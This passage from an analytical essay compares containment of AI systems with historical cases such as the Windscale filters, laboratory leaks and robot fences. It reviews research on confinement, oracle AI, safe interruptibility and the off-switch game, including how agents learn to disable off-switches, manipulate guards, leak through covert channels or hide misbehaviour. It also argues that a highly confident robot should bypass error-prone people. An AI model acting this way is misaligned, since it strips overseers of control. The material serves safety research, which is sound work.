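This makes Asilomar weaker evidence for containment than its reputation suggests. If the hazard was small, ordinary laboratories might have done no worse, and nobody learned whether the barriers would have stopped a dangerous organism. The case does support building early and revising later, because the scientists expected to change their rules and containment let them find out safely that they could. The restrictions were a moderate burden. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was trying to make human insulin in bacteria, had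 to take its work to a British military laboratory to find a P4 room. Containment still came after the technique, though before the experiments that people feared most.

### Filters on top of the chimneys

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. To cool each reactor, fans blew two tons of air a second through its graphite core and straight up a 120-metre chimney. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research establishment, calculated what a fire would release through the chimney. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter that much air.

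Price's worry reached Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, who came back from a visit to the United States convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then the chimneys were too far along for filters at the base, so the builders put them at the top. Engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies" (American Nuclear Society, *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, 2025).

In October 1957 operators heated the core of the first Windscale reactor to release energy that had built up in the graphite. The procedure was routine, but this time the uranium caught fire. About 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped over 10 and 11 October (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reported the reanalysis that doubled the older estimates of the release.

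It is less certain how much the filters caught, and accounts of the accident differ on how much they helped. According to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, the harm to people could have been even worse without them, while Nuclear Engineering International stresses that two major releases got past them. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of the chemical forms of radioactive iodine, describes the iodine at Windscale as volatile. Filters that stop dust let vapour through more easily, so the Windscale filters probably caught a larger share of the radioactive dust than of the iodine.

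The authorities also banned milk from the worst-affected strip of coast for about six weeks, and about three million litres was poured away. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, cite an estimate that the ban, if everyone obeyed it, halved the total thyroid dose in the surrounding part of Cumbria. They tracked thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020 among people born in the county between 1950 and 1958. Five of the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas developed the disease, a rate about two thirds of that elsewhere in Cumbria. With so few cases, the true ratio could lie between a quarter and one and a half, so the study can rule out a large increase but not a small one.

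Windscale is better evidence than Asilomar for building containment first, because the danger was real and the filters were already in place when the fire started. Filters ordered afterwards would have been useless. But they were a partial fix for a poor design, which released air from the core directly into the atmosphere. Calder Hall, the nuclear power station that opened next door in 1956, kept its cooling gas in a closed circuit.

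### Laboratories that leak

Microbiologists worked with dangerous germs for decades before they had much containment. An early survey found 50 laboratory cases of typhoid going back to 1885, six of them fatal. Investigators knew the route of infection in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the victim had sucked liquid into a glass tube by mouth. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories counted 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Fatal bacterial infections fell sharply after laboratories adopted ventilated safety cabinets in the 1960s.

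*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful count for the modern period. A search of journals, databases and news reports found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Only three infections involved germs in the highest risk group, partly because far fewer people work in the strictest laboratories, and perhaps also because those laboratories are safer.

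Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 accidental escapes. In 12, the germ got past the outer barrier, and in the other four it left its cabinet or container but not the laboratory. One of the four involved forgotten smallpox vials that NIH staff found in cold storage in 2014. Most escapes made nobody ill. The main exception was at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, where using expired disinfectant in 2019 led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease people usually catch from livestock. The SARS virus, which had caused an epidemic in 2003, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within about a year, and the Beijing escape led to 11 cases.

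These numbers are a minimum. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, and serious accidents are more likely to be published than minor ones. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects American reporting more than American carelessness. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the infections, so a few more could have changed the total a great deal. No one knows how many hours people spent working with these germs, so it is impossible to calculate a rate or to judge whether sixteen escapes in nearly 22 years is a good record or a bad one.

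The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, shows how containment can decay. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health studied the virus at Pirbright, in Surrey, on a site it shared with Merial, a vaccine manufacturer. Spratt (2007) concluded in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that the outbreak strain almost certainly came from this site, since nobody believed it was still circulating in nature.

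Inspectors were concerned about the drains, but found no fault with the air filters or the low air pressure that keeps germs inside the laboratories. Merial grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches and disinfected its waste, but probably not completely. The waste then ran through a pipe to a final treatment plant. Because the waste might contain live virus, the regulator counted the pipe as part of the highest grade of containment, but the pipe was old and very likely leaked. The institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing it for years without finding the money. Spratt thought that virus had most likely reached the soil this way and that vehicles had carried it to a farm, but could not establish which of the two laboratories it came from.

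Vets confirmed foot and mouth disease on 3 August 2007, and within hours the government banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain. The disease reached eight premises before the last case on 30 September. The outbreak cost the responsible department £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008). The official who regulated the site had known that live virus probably entered the drains, but trusted the final treatment to kill it. Anderson blamed the system more than this official, and wrote of "a creeping degradation of standards" that many people had accepted. On 19 November, two weeks after ministers let Merial restart, a faulty valve released virus into the drains again. Engineers had repaired the drains by then, and the virus stayed inside them.

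Pirbright had containment in place long before the outbreak, as a containment-first approach requires, but it still leaked. Building the barrier first does little good unless somebody keeps inspecting it and has the money to repair it.

### Fences and gentler robots

General Motors installed the first industrial robot, a Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey in 1961. Early robot arms were strong and fast, and had no sensors to detect people in their way. The usual protection was a fence with a gate wired to the power supply, so opening the gate stopped the robot. This works well because the arm is bolted to the floor and an engineer can measure how far it reaches.

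People still have to enter robot enclosures for some jobs. In 1979 a machine at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. Two years later Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, entered a robot's enclosure without cutting the power, and the arm pushed him into another machine. The United States did not have a national safety standard for industrial robots until 1986, 25 years after the first Unimate.

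In 2008 the Danish company Universal Robots began selling a light arm that could work beside people, often without a fence. It moves slowly and stops when it meets unexpected resistance. The International Organization for Standardization published detailed limits for such robots in 2016, based partly on experiments that measured how hard a machine could press on volunteers before it hurt. The permitted speed follows from a simple model of a collision:

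*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the largest force allowed on a part of the body, *k* is the stiffness of that part, and *μ* is the product of the masses of the arm and the body part divided by their sum. For a brief blow to the chest, *F* is 280 newtons and *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre. If the effective mass is 15 kilograms for the moving arm and 40 kilograms for the chest, *μ* is about 11 kilograms and the arm may move at up to about half a metre per second, a very slow walking pace.

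Force limits have not replaced fences. Factories still enclose robots that swing car doors at speed, and even a force-limited robot needs an enclosure if it carries a blade. But factories relied on external barriers until engineers had a limit inside the machine that they could trust, which is encouraging for people who see AI containment as temporary, as Babcock and colleagues do. Engineers could trust that limit because anyone can check a robot's force with a gauge, and because dedicated safety circuits can stop the arm regardless of its program. AI developers have no such gauge. Bengio's proposed guardrail would have to estimate an action's harm before blocking it, and harm is much harder to measure than force.

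### Whether the examples are too flattering

People remember Cockcroft's filters because a fire proved him right. If the reactor had run without trouble until it closed, people might still mock the filters as over-cautious. Nothing went wrong after Asilomar, so its admirers can credit the containment whether or not it was needed. A fairer test would choose technologies without looking at how they turned out, note when each got its containment, and compare the damage.

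Reactor accidents allow a rough comparison. *Airborne Radioiodine* lists four that released enough radioactive iodine to matter for public health: Windscale, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The reactor at Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, and little iodine got out even though much of the core melted. Chernobyl had no such building and released far more than any of the others. Fukushima's containment failed after a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. The comparison favours barriers, although Fukushima shows that one event can both cause an accident and disable the protection against it. The comparison may also understate the case for barriers, because a list of releases leaves out every accident in which the barrier held completely.

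Containment-first does not help with technologies that seem harmless at first. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody could have contained them in advance, because nobody knew they were dangerous. This is a plain example of Collingridge's dilemma, and a history of famous barriers leaves such cases out.

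### What carries over to AI

The best-supported lesson is that containment needs upkeep, because this hardly depends on what is being contained. A developer that tests a sandbox once and then trains several generations of models in it is in the same position as the managers at Pirbright, whose containment system was well designed but relied on an old pipe. The people who knew about the pipe did not control the budget, and that can happen just as easily in a software company.

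Windscale also suggests having more than one layer of protection and planning for a leak. The milk ban reduced the harm from iodine that had already passed the filters. It worked partly because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the ban only had to last a few weeks. A copied AI model does not decay, and germs are a closer comparison because they multiply after they escape. Even then, the British government could at least find and kill the infected cattle.

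In all four cases, people partly understood the hazard before they faced it at full scale. Price could calculate what a fire would release, and any engineer could measure a robot's reach. AI developers can similarly test a model's hacking ability against practice targets. For dangers nobody has yet observed, their position is closer to that of the chemists of 1930.

Reliability estimates carry over least well to AI. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million times. Engineers can use this calculation for valves and filters if they watch for common causes of failure, such as a flood or a cut in the maintenance budget. Iodine vapour only moves with the air, but something that looks for gaps can keep trying the first barrier until it gets through and then start on the second, which makes the calculation invalid.

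Pathogens are the closest to an exception, because bacteria exposed to an antibiotic often evolve resistance, which can resemble a search for a way out. But evolution produces variants blindly and keeps those that survive, so it cannot prepare for a barrier the bacteria have not yet met. Curtiss's strain survived at first because it happened to make slime, and once he removed that ability, the bacteria could not work out another way to survive. An AI agent that plans can study a barrier before it tries anything, so even a perfect record of containing pathogens would be little evidence of how well containment holds against an intelligent opponent.

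## What must containment block when the contained system has to be useful?

AI containment is harder in one respect than filtering the air at Windscale, where nobody wanted the iodine. The filters could let the cooling air pass and hold back as much of the rest as possible. People want information from an AI system, but the system also influences people and other machines through information. A system that affects nothing outside its container is safe but useless, so designers have to choose which effects to allow and how large they can be.

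### Routes that nobody meant as channels

Computer scientists were working on part of this problem in the early 1970s. Suppose a firm pays to run somebody else's program on its own accounts. The program has to read the accounts to be useful, but the firm doesn't want the program's owner to see them. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) named the task of preventing such leaks. Lampson, who worked at Xerox, pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong result because it usually leaves no evidence.

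Some leaks go through storage, such as files that both the program and its owner can open. Others go through legitimate channels such as the bill, which the owner has to see. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy a shared computer is.

Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would stop all of these leaks. Lampson thought it impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. The alternative is to list and control every channel, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Controlling them could also be expensive, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage might only limit how much the covert channels can carry. Steven Lipner took a similar view in his 1975 reply, as summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University.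 He thought designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably.

Lampson's definition bars a confined program from sending information to anyone except its caller, the customer running it. That exception was harmless in his example because the customer owned the data and wanted the results. With a powerful AI system, the customer is one of the people who need protection, so even a complete solution to Lampson's problem would leave the main route for harm open.

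### A simulated world that leaks nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter ideal in 2010. Developers would create advanced AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaved there, and let it act on the real world only once they thought it safe. Ideally, nothing would leak out of the simulation before then. Chalmers concluded that such a leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI system is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them.

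Chalmers also thought developers would have to stop information from getting in, because a system that understood human psychology could choose its behaviour to suit whoever was watching. Some information would get in anyway, because people design the simulated world and an intelligent system might infer something about them from the design.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that leakage cannot be zero. The risk still depends on how people observe the system. Chalmers accepted that some leakage was unavoidable and still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages of AI, though he expected that a superintelligence that wanted to leave one would succeed. He also acknowledged that the computer running the simulation would limit how fast the system could think, and that simulating detailed physics would take a great deal of computing power.

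### What the limits have to cover

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container. The broadest is that developers should know everything the system interacts with and prevent any other contact. This covers networks and physical effects as well as ordinary inputs and outputs. An air gap removes the obvious network connection, but developers sometimes accidentally create new ones while working around a technical problem.

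Developers also need an accurate view of what is happening inside, so the system must not be able to edit the logs. Automatic checks must be able to halt the system, and it must not be able to remove them or study them in detail. Repeating a test with the same inputs should give the same result, so that developers can investigate odd behaviour. To help prevent stray copies and remnants, developers must be able to restore the hardware to its original state after each test, and tests running at the same time must have no way to communicate.

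Monitoring also creates outputs, because people read the logs and alarms. Since a clever system might manipulate its guards, Babcock and colleagues would forbid two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. Above a higher level, they would handle even its log files with great care. In 2017 they added that an alarm might have to omit details of what set it off, so the guards would know only that something had happened.

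*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a more recent list of limits. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and some depend on what the system cannot do. For example, a developer might state that the system cannot send commands to industrial equipment, reach the internet, run unapproved tools, or handle anything except text. Designers impose some of the listed limits, for example by disabling a tool, and assume others, such as the system's inability or refusal to do something. Only the imposed limits are containment, and a developer who relies on the assumed ones needs separate evidence for them.

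If developers made every limit as strict as possible, each one would rule out something that people want.

| What to limit | Strictest version | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | No connection | Looking things up, working with live services |
| Physical effects | No control of any machine | Robots, automated laboratories |
| Outputs | A few permitted answers | Essays, designs, repaired software |
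| Inputs | Nothing about people or current events | Most questions that people ask |
| Readers | A few trained staff | Public use |
| Copies | One, wiped after each test | Serving many users at once |

Babcock and colleagues call containment light if it is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work or the system, and heavy if it severely reduces what the system can do or how easily people can develop it. Most of the limits in the table are heavy. In 2017 the group described another weakness of heavy containment. Researchers may put up with an awkward container until it blocks something they need to do, and then break part of it. A lighter container that people leave intact could therefore protect them better.

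### Systems that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Because it does without networks and machinery, its keepers can concentrate on the questions, the answers and the people who read them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

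Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) explain in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle remains dangerous even in a perfect box, because it affects the world through its answers and might choose them to gain more control instead of to inform. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would lead to its release, and they looked for designs that would still be safe.

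A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its keepers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just yes and no. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which distinguishes two possibilities. Each further answer doubles that number, so 20 answers can distinguish 1,048,576. A message of 1,000 ASCII characters can carry up to 7,000 bits, because each character is one of 128. Ordinary English carries less because it is more predictable than random characters, but it still allows far more messages of that length than anyone could check in advance.

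The same arithmetic shows how much usefulness the keepers give up. A repair to a program might take up ten lines of 40 characters each, or 2,800 bits. An oracle limited to yes-or-no answers could need 2,800 questions to convey that repair, and a person would have to come up with each one.

Safe answers may combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine keepers who trust any answer of up to five bits. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, but the keepers have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they could ask two oracles for five bits each. This works if they can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. If they can judge only the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. For a similar reason, an oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message across its answers to several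 questions.

An answer of only a few bits can still have serious consequences. If the question is whether a new reactor is safe to start, a wrong yes could do more damage than a long and mistaken essay on reactors. Limiting output is much better at preventing copies of the model from leaving than at preventing harmful answers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. Sending it out would take about 250,000 years at one yes-or-no answer per second, and 36 years at one 1,000-character message per second. The keepers would still have to stop anyone from carrying the file out on a disk.

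### Answers that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle may give long answers, but it gets no reward for influencing anyone. On a small, random share of occasions, an automatic system hides the answer from everybody, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. The reward is

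*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, *F* is the quantity to predict, and *o* is the oracle's prediction. *S* is a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when *o* is the expected value of *F*. Since *I* is 0 whenever anyone reads the answer, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

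That prediction may be wrong once people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers read the predictions. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction, a fully trained oracle predicts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would come true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but to find it the oracle would have to account for its own influence. The network's error went to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

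Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, accepts that an oracle's answers will influence events, since people consult it to decide how to act. The problem arises when several different answers would each come true if announced. If investors will read the oracle's estimate of a start-up's chances, for example, 10% and 90% might both prove correct once announced, so an oracle that picks one is deciding the company's future. Heitzig proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance, so that it has no choice to make. The founder may learn less from a wide range than from a single number, but the oracle could give her that number only by choosing for her.

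Honest answers can also do harm through the people who read them. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, modelled a conflict in which an attacker and a defender can both read an AI system's advice. In one of their games, a treasure worth 1 is hidden in one of two places, and the players split it if both find it. If both guess, each can expect a half. If only the defender learns where it is, she can expect three quarters. If the advice is public, both find the treasure and each gets a half, which is no better than guessing.

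Mattsson and colleagues also proved that in nearly all conflicts where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy also lets an attacker at least as able as she is find his. Revealing less sometimes helps the defender. In another game, revealing only the facts that favour her raises her payoff from a half, which she gets under full disclosure, to three quarters. A developer could also try to find out who is asking and answer only defenders, or make all the advice vaguer. Mattsson and colleagues expect competition to discourage developers from deliberately making their products less useful.

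### Learning across the boundary

Most of the oracles in these arguments can already answer questions when they are put in the box. A learning system has to acquire that ability, so material enters the box throughout its development. Chalmers wanted to keep information about people away from the system, but the text that language models learn from is largely such information. They learn from it before there is a capable system to test, and they would be much less useful without it.

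Feedback also has to cross the containment boundary. When a low-bandwidth oracle picks a stock, its reward depends on how the stock performs after its keepers have acted on the answer. The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that are hidden from people. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Hiding more answers would speed up learning but leave fewer for people to use. People also have to find out what the correct answers to the hidden questions were. For example, the oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment when its answer is hidden.

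LawZero, a non-profit organisation where Bengio leads research, is trying to reduce this traffic with a design called the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe three things that make a system an agent: the actions open to it, its goals, and its intelligence. They want to limit the actions and goals while increasing the intelligence. The design centres on a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The predictor still needs humanity's accumulated text, but the developers would label each claim with its source, so that it learns that somebody said the Earth is flat without treating the claim as true.

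*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the predictor inside the box from the beginning, on a fixed set of data, and never returning the effects of its published answers as a reward. This is meant to make it very unlikely that the predictor develops preferences about what happens in the world. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that had already formed.

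This gives the developers a cleaner boundary, but the predictor cannot learn by trial and error. That rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for its effects on the world, a common way to make agents more capable. The design is also unfinished. According to a summary of Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio, critics doubt that it would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may come too late to matter.

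### Systems that have to act

A company that asks an oracle how to repair its software has to copy the answer, try it, report the error and ask again. An agent can do all of this itself, which is why companies pay for agents. If the company takes away the agent's access to its files, the company has to do these steps itself again.

The distinction between an oracle and an agent can also disappear if staff carry out everything the oracle recommends without checking it, because the oracle then acts through them, though slowly. LawZero's predictor could become part of an agent too. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency into separate code that people can inspect and use the predictor as a guardrail. Their safety argument covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but not what people use the whole system for.

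Each tool an agent uses also extends the boundary. By Lampson's rule, any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined itself. An agent that books travel may call an airline's website, a payment service and a calendar, none of which its developer controls. The developer can restrict what the agent sends them, but the agent has to send some information to book a flight.

Limits don't always make an agent less useful, however. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compared an agent for business software with the same agent without its safety layers, which checked permissions, rejected invalid actions and asked for confirmation. In 25 trials, the agent with safety layers completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action, while the one without them completed 17. When the safety layers rejected an action, they returned an error explaining the problem, which the model could use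 to correct its mistake. Without them, the model received generic errors and tried again or falsely reported success.

The test was small, and the safety layers were catching errors, which is easier than stopping a system that is looking for a way around them. But blocking actions that a job never requires, such as access to a company's servers for an agent that books travel, should barely reduce the agent's usefulness and may even help. Containment is harder when the job requires the dangerous access itself, as it does for an agent that repairs those servers.

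## How does a learning system respond to limits placed on it?

A company that lets an AI agent repair its servers might ask an engineer to watch it and stop it before it does anything rash. If the agent has finished learning, stopping it delays the work a little but doesn't change the agent. If it is still learning, the interruption becomes part of its experience, and it misses the reward for finishing the repair. Training that adjusts behaviour according to rewards will then also adjust it in response to the engineer's interventions, unless somebody designs the training to prevent this. Theorists have worked out the effect for a few idealised systems, and it depends on how the system learns and what it is designed to maximise.

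### The robot and the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which its owners need more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The owners only want to keep the robot dry and would still like it to go out. But the shutdowns lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay indoors.

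A robot that avoids interruption by staying inside and sorting too many boxes is only a nuisance. But if it could disable its red button, it could avoid interruption without staying inside, and it would earn a reward of 1 on every trip.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning to act as though they would never happen again. Such an agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. At each point in the agent's actual history, including any interruptions, the formal definition compares how much reward the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the best possible policy would each earn from then on without interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference shrinks to zero over time, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever they make the agent do.

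To achieve this, they first had interruptions replace the agent's action rather than change its surroundings. When it rains, the override makes the robot stop, and the learning algorithm records "stop" as if the robot had chosen it. "Carry a box" is recorded only when the robot really does it, and it earns 1 each time. If the algorithm also recorded "carry a box" on wet days, with a reward of 0, almost any learner would estimate the job's value at only 0.5.

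The rest depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is its new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards, which can be 1 for a trip this short. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action available in the new situation. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an override forced it.

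Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or stop, worth 0. Going out earns nothing in itself. Q-learning therefore values going out at max(1, 0) = 1 in any weather, and the robot goes out. Sarsa's target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles at 0.5 and the robot stays in to earn 0.6. If it rained on fewer than 40% of trips, the Sarsa robot would go out too.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They also found a small repair for Sarsa, which is to update its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the override imposed.

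The Q-learning robot's estimate is wrong as a forecast of the reward it will receive. Half its trips produce no reward, and it would collect more by staying in. Safe interruptibility depends on this error, because an agent that correctly predicted the interruptions and maximised the reward that was left would have a reason to avoid them.

### What the proof requires

The theorems for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other, so they do not cover irreversible mistakes such as deleting the only copy of a database. They also require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if the override always works. The proof therefore allows the override to fail sometimes, but less often over time. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the override works with probability 1 − 1/log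 *t* at step *t*. It would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, which few engineers would accept on a live server. A second schedule, based on the number of visits to each situation, reduces failures to 1% after 10,000 visits.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that no real computer could run, which learns to do well in every environment a deterministic program could produce. They offered this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that a very capable agent can be indifferent to interruption, although somebody has to build the indifference in.

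An operator might also want more than indifference. If the company shuts its agent down at two every morning, the agent should save its work beforehand, but an agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

Developers of language models mostly use policy-gradient methods rather than Q-learning or Sarsa. These methods adjust the model's parameters to make an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this general kind can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, class both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification is sometimes enough to fix this. If the warehouse robot learned this way, its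 average reward would be 0.5 for trips and 0.6 for sorting, so it would gradually learn to stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving the interrupted attempts out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose the engineer stops the server agent whenever a deletion looks dangerous. If the developer discards those attempts, the agent trains only on the deletions that looked safe enough to allow, and deleting files appears to be a better idea than it is.

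Leike and colleagues turned the problem into a small computer game. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a square that has an even chance of freezing the agent until the game ends, after 100 steps. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour to step on a button. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour takes 12. The direct route then earns 44 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28, while the detour earns 38. The reward the agent sees therefore favours disabling the mechanism. They ran two learning algorithms on this and similar games, and neither did well on safety standards hidden from the agent. They had expected this, since neither algorithm had any means of meeting those standards.

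In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that some common algorithms ignore overrides of their actions completely, while others learn to avoid overrides that reduce their reward, to varying degrees. A developer can therefore prevent some resistance by choosing the right algorithm. Monitoring can cause a similar problem, because penalising detected misbehaviour can teach a system to hide it.

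### A reason to keep the switch

The safely interruptible robot learns nothing from its interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead examines when a robot would want to keep its off-switch because it could learn from a person's decision to press it.

Their robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. It wants what is best for her but is unsure of *U*. It can act without consulting her, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she knows *U* and chooses rationally, she allows the action when *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

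Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. Taking averages preserves both inequalities, so E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the robot then learns something useful from the person's choice.

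Suppose that *U* is +10 or −8 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because the person blocks the bad action and the robot loses nothing. If the odds are 99 to 1 that the action is good, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot gains only 0.08 by waiting.

People also make mistakes, so the last column of the table gives the error rate at which waiting stops being better, assuming the person is wrong equally often about good and bad actions.

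| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Error rate that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.982 | 9.99 | 0.08% |

An unsure robot should defer even to a person who is wrong 40% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 0.8% of the time, and few people are that reliable.

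Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

*π*(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The paper's example of a large second term is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler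 does not.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because a very unsure robot cannot pick out actions worth proposing. The loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from. *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

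The robot's reason to defer weakens as it learns what people want, which is a problem for containment. This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, because it would then rarely do anything the person would have stopped. The guarantee also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot can learn about *U* in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration". A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want before anyone gives it a task, so a person at a switch is far from its only source of information.

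The same paper cites later work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on people who are not perfectly rational. A robot that understands such a person well can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her orders, so insisting on obedience can make it less useful to her.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

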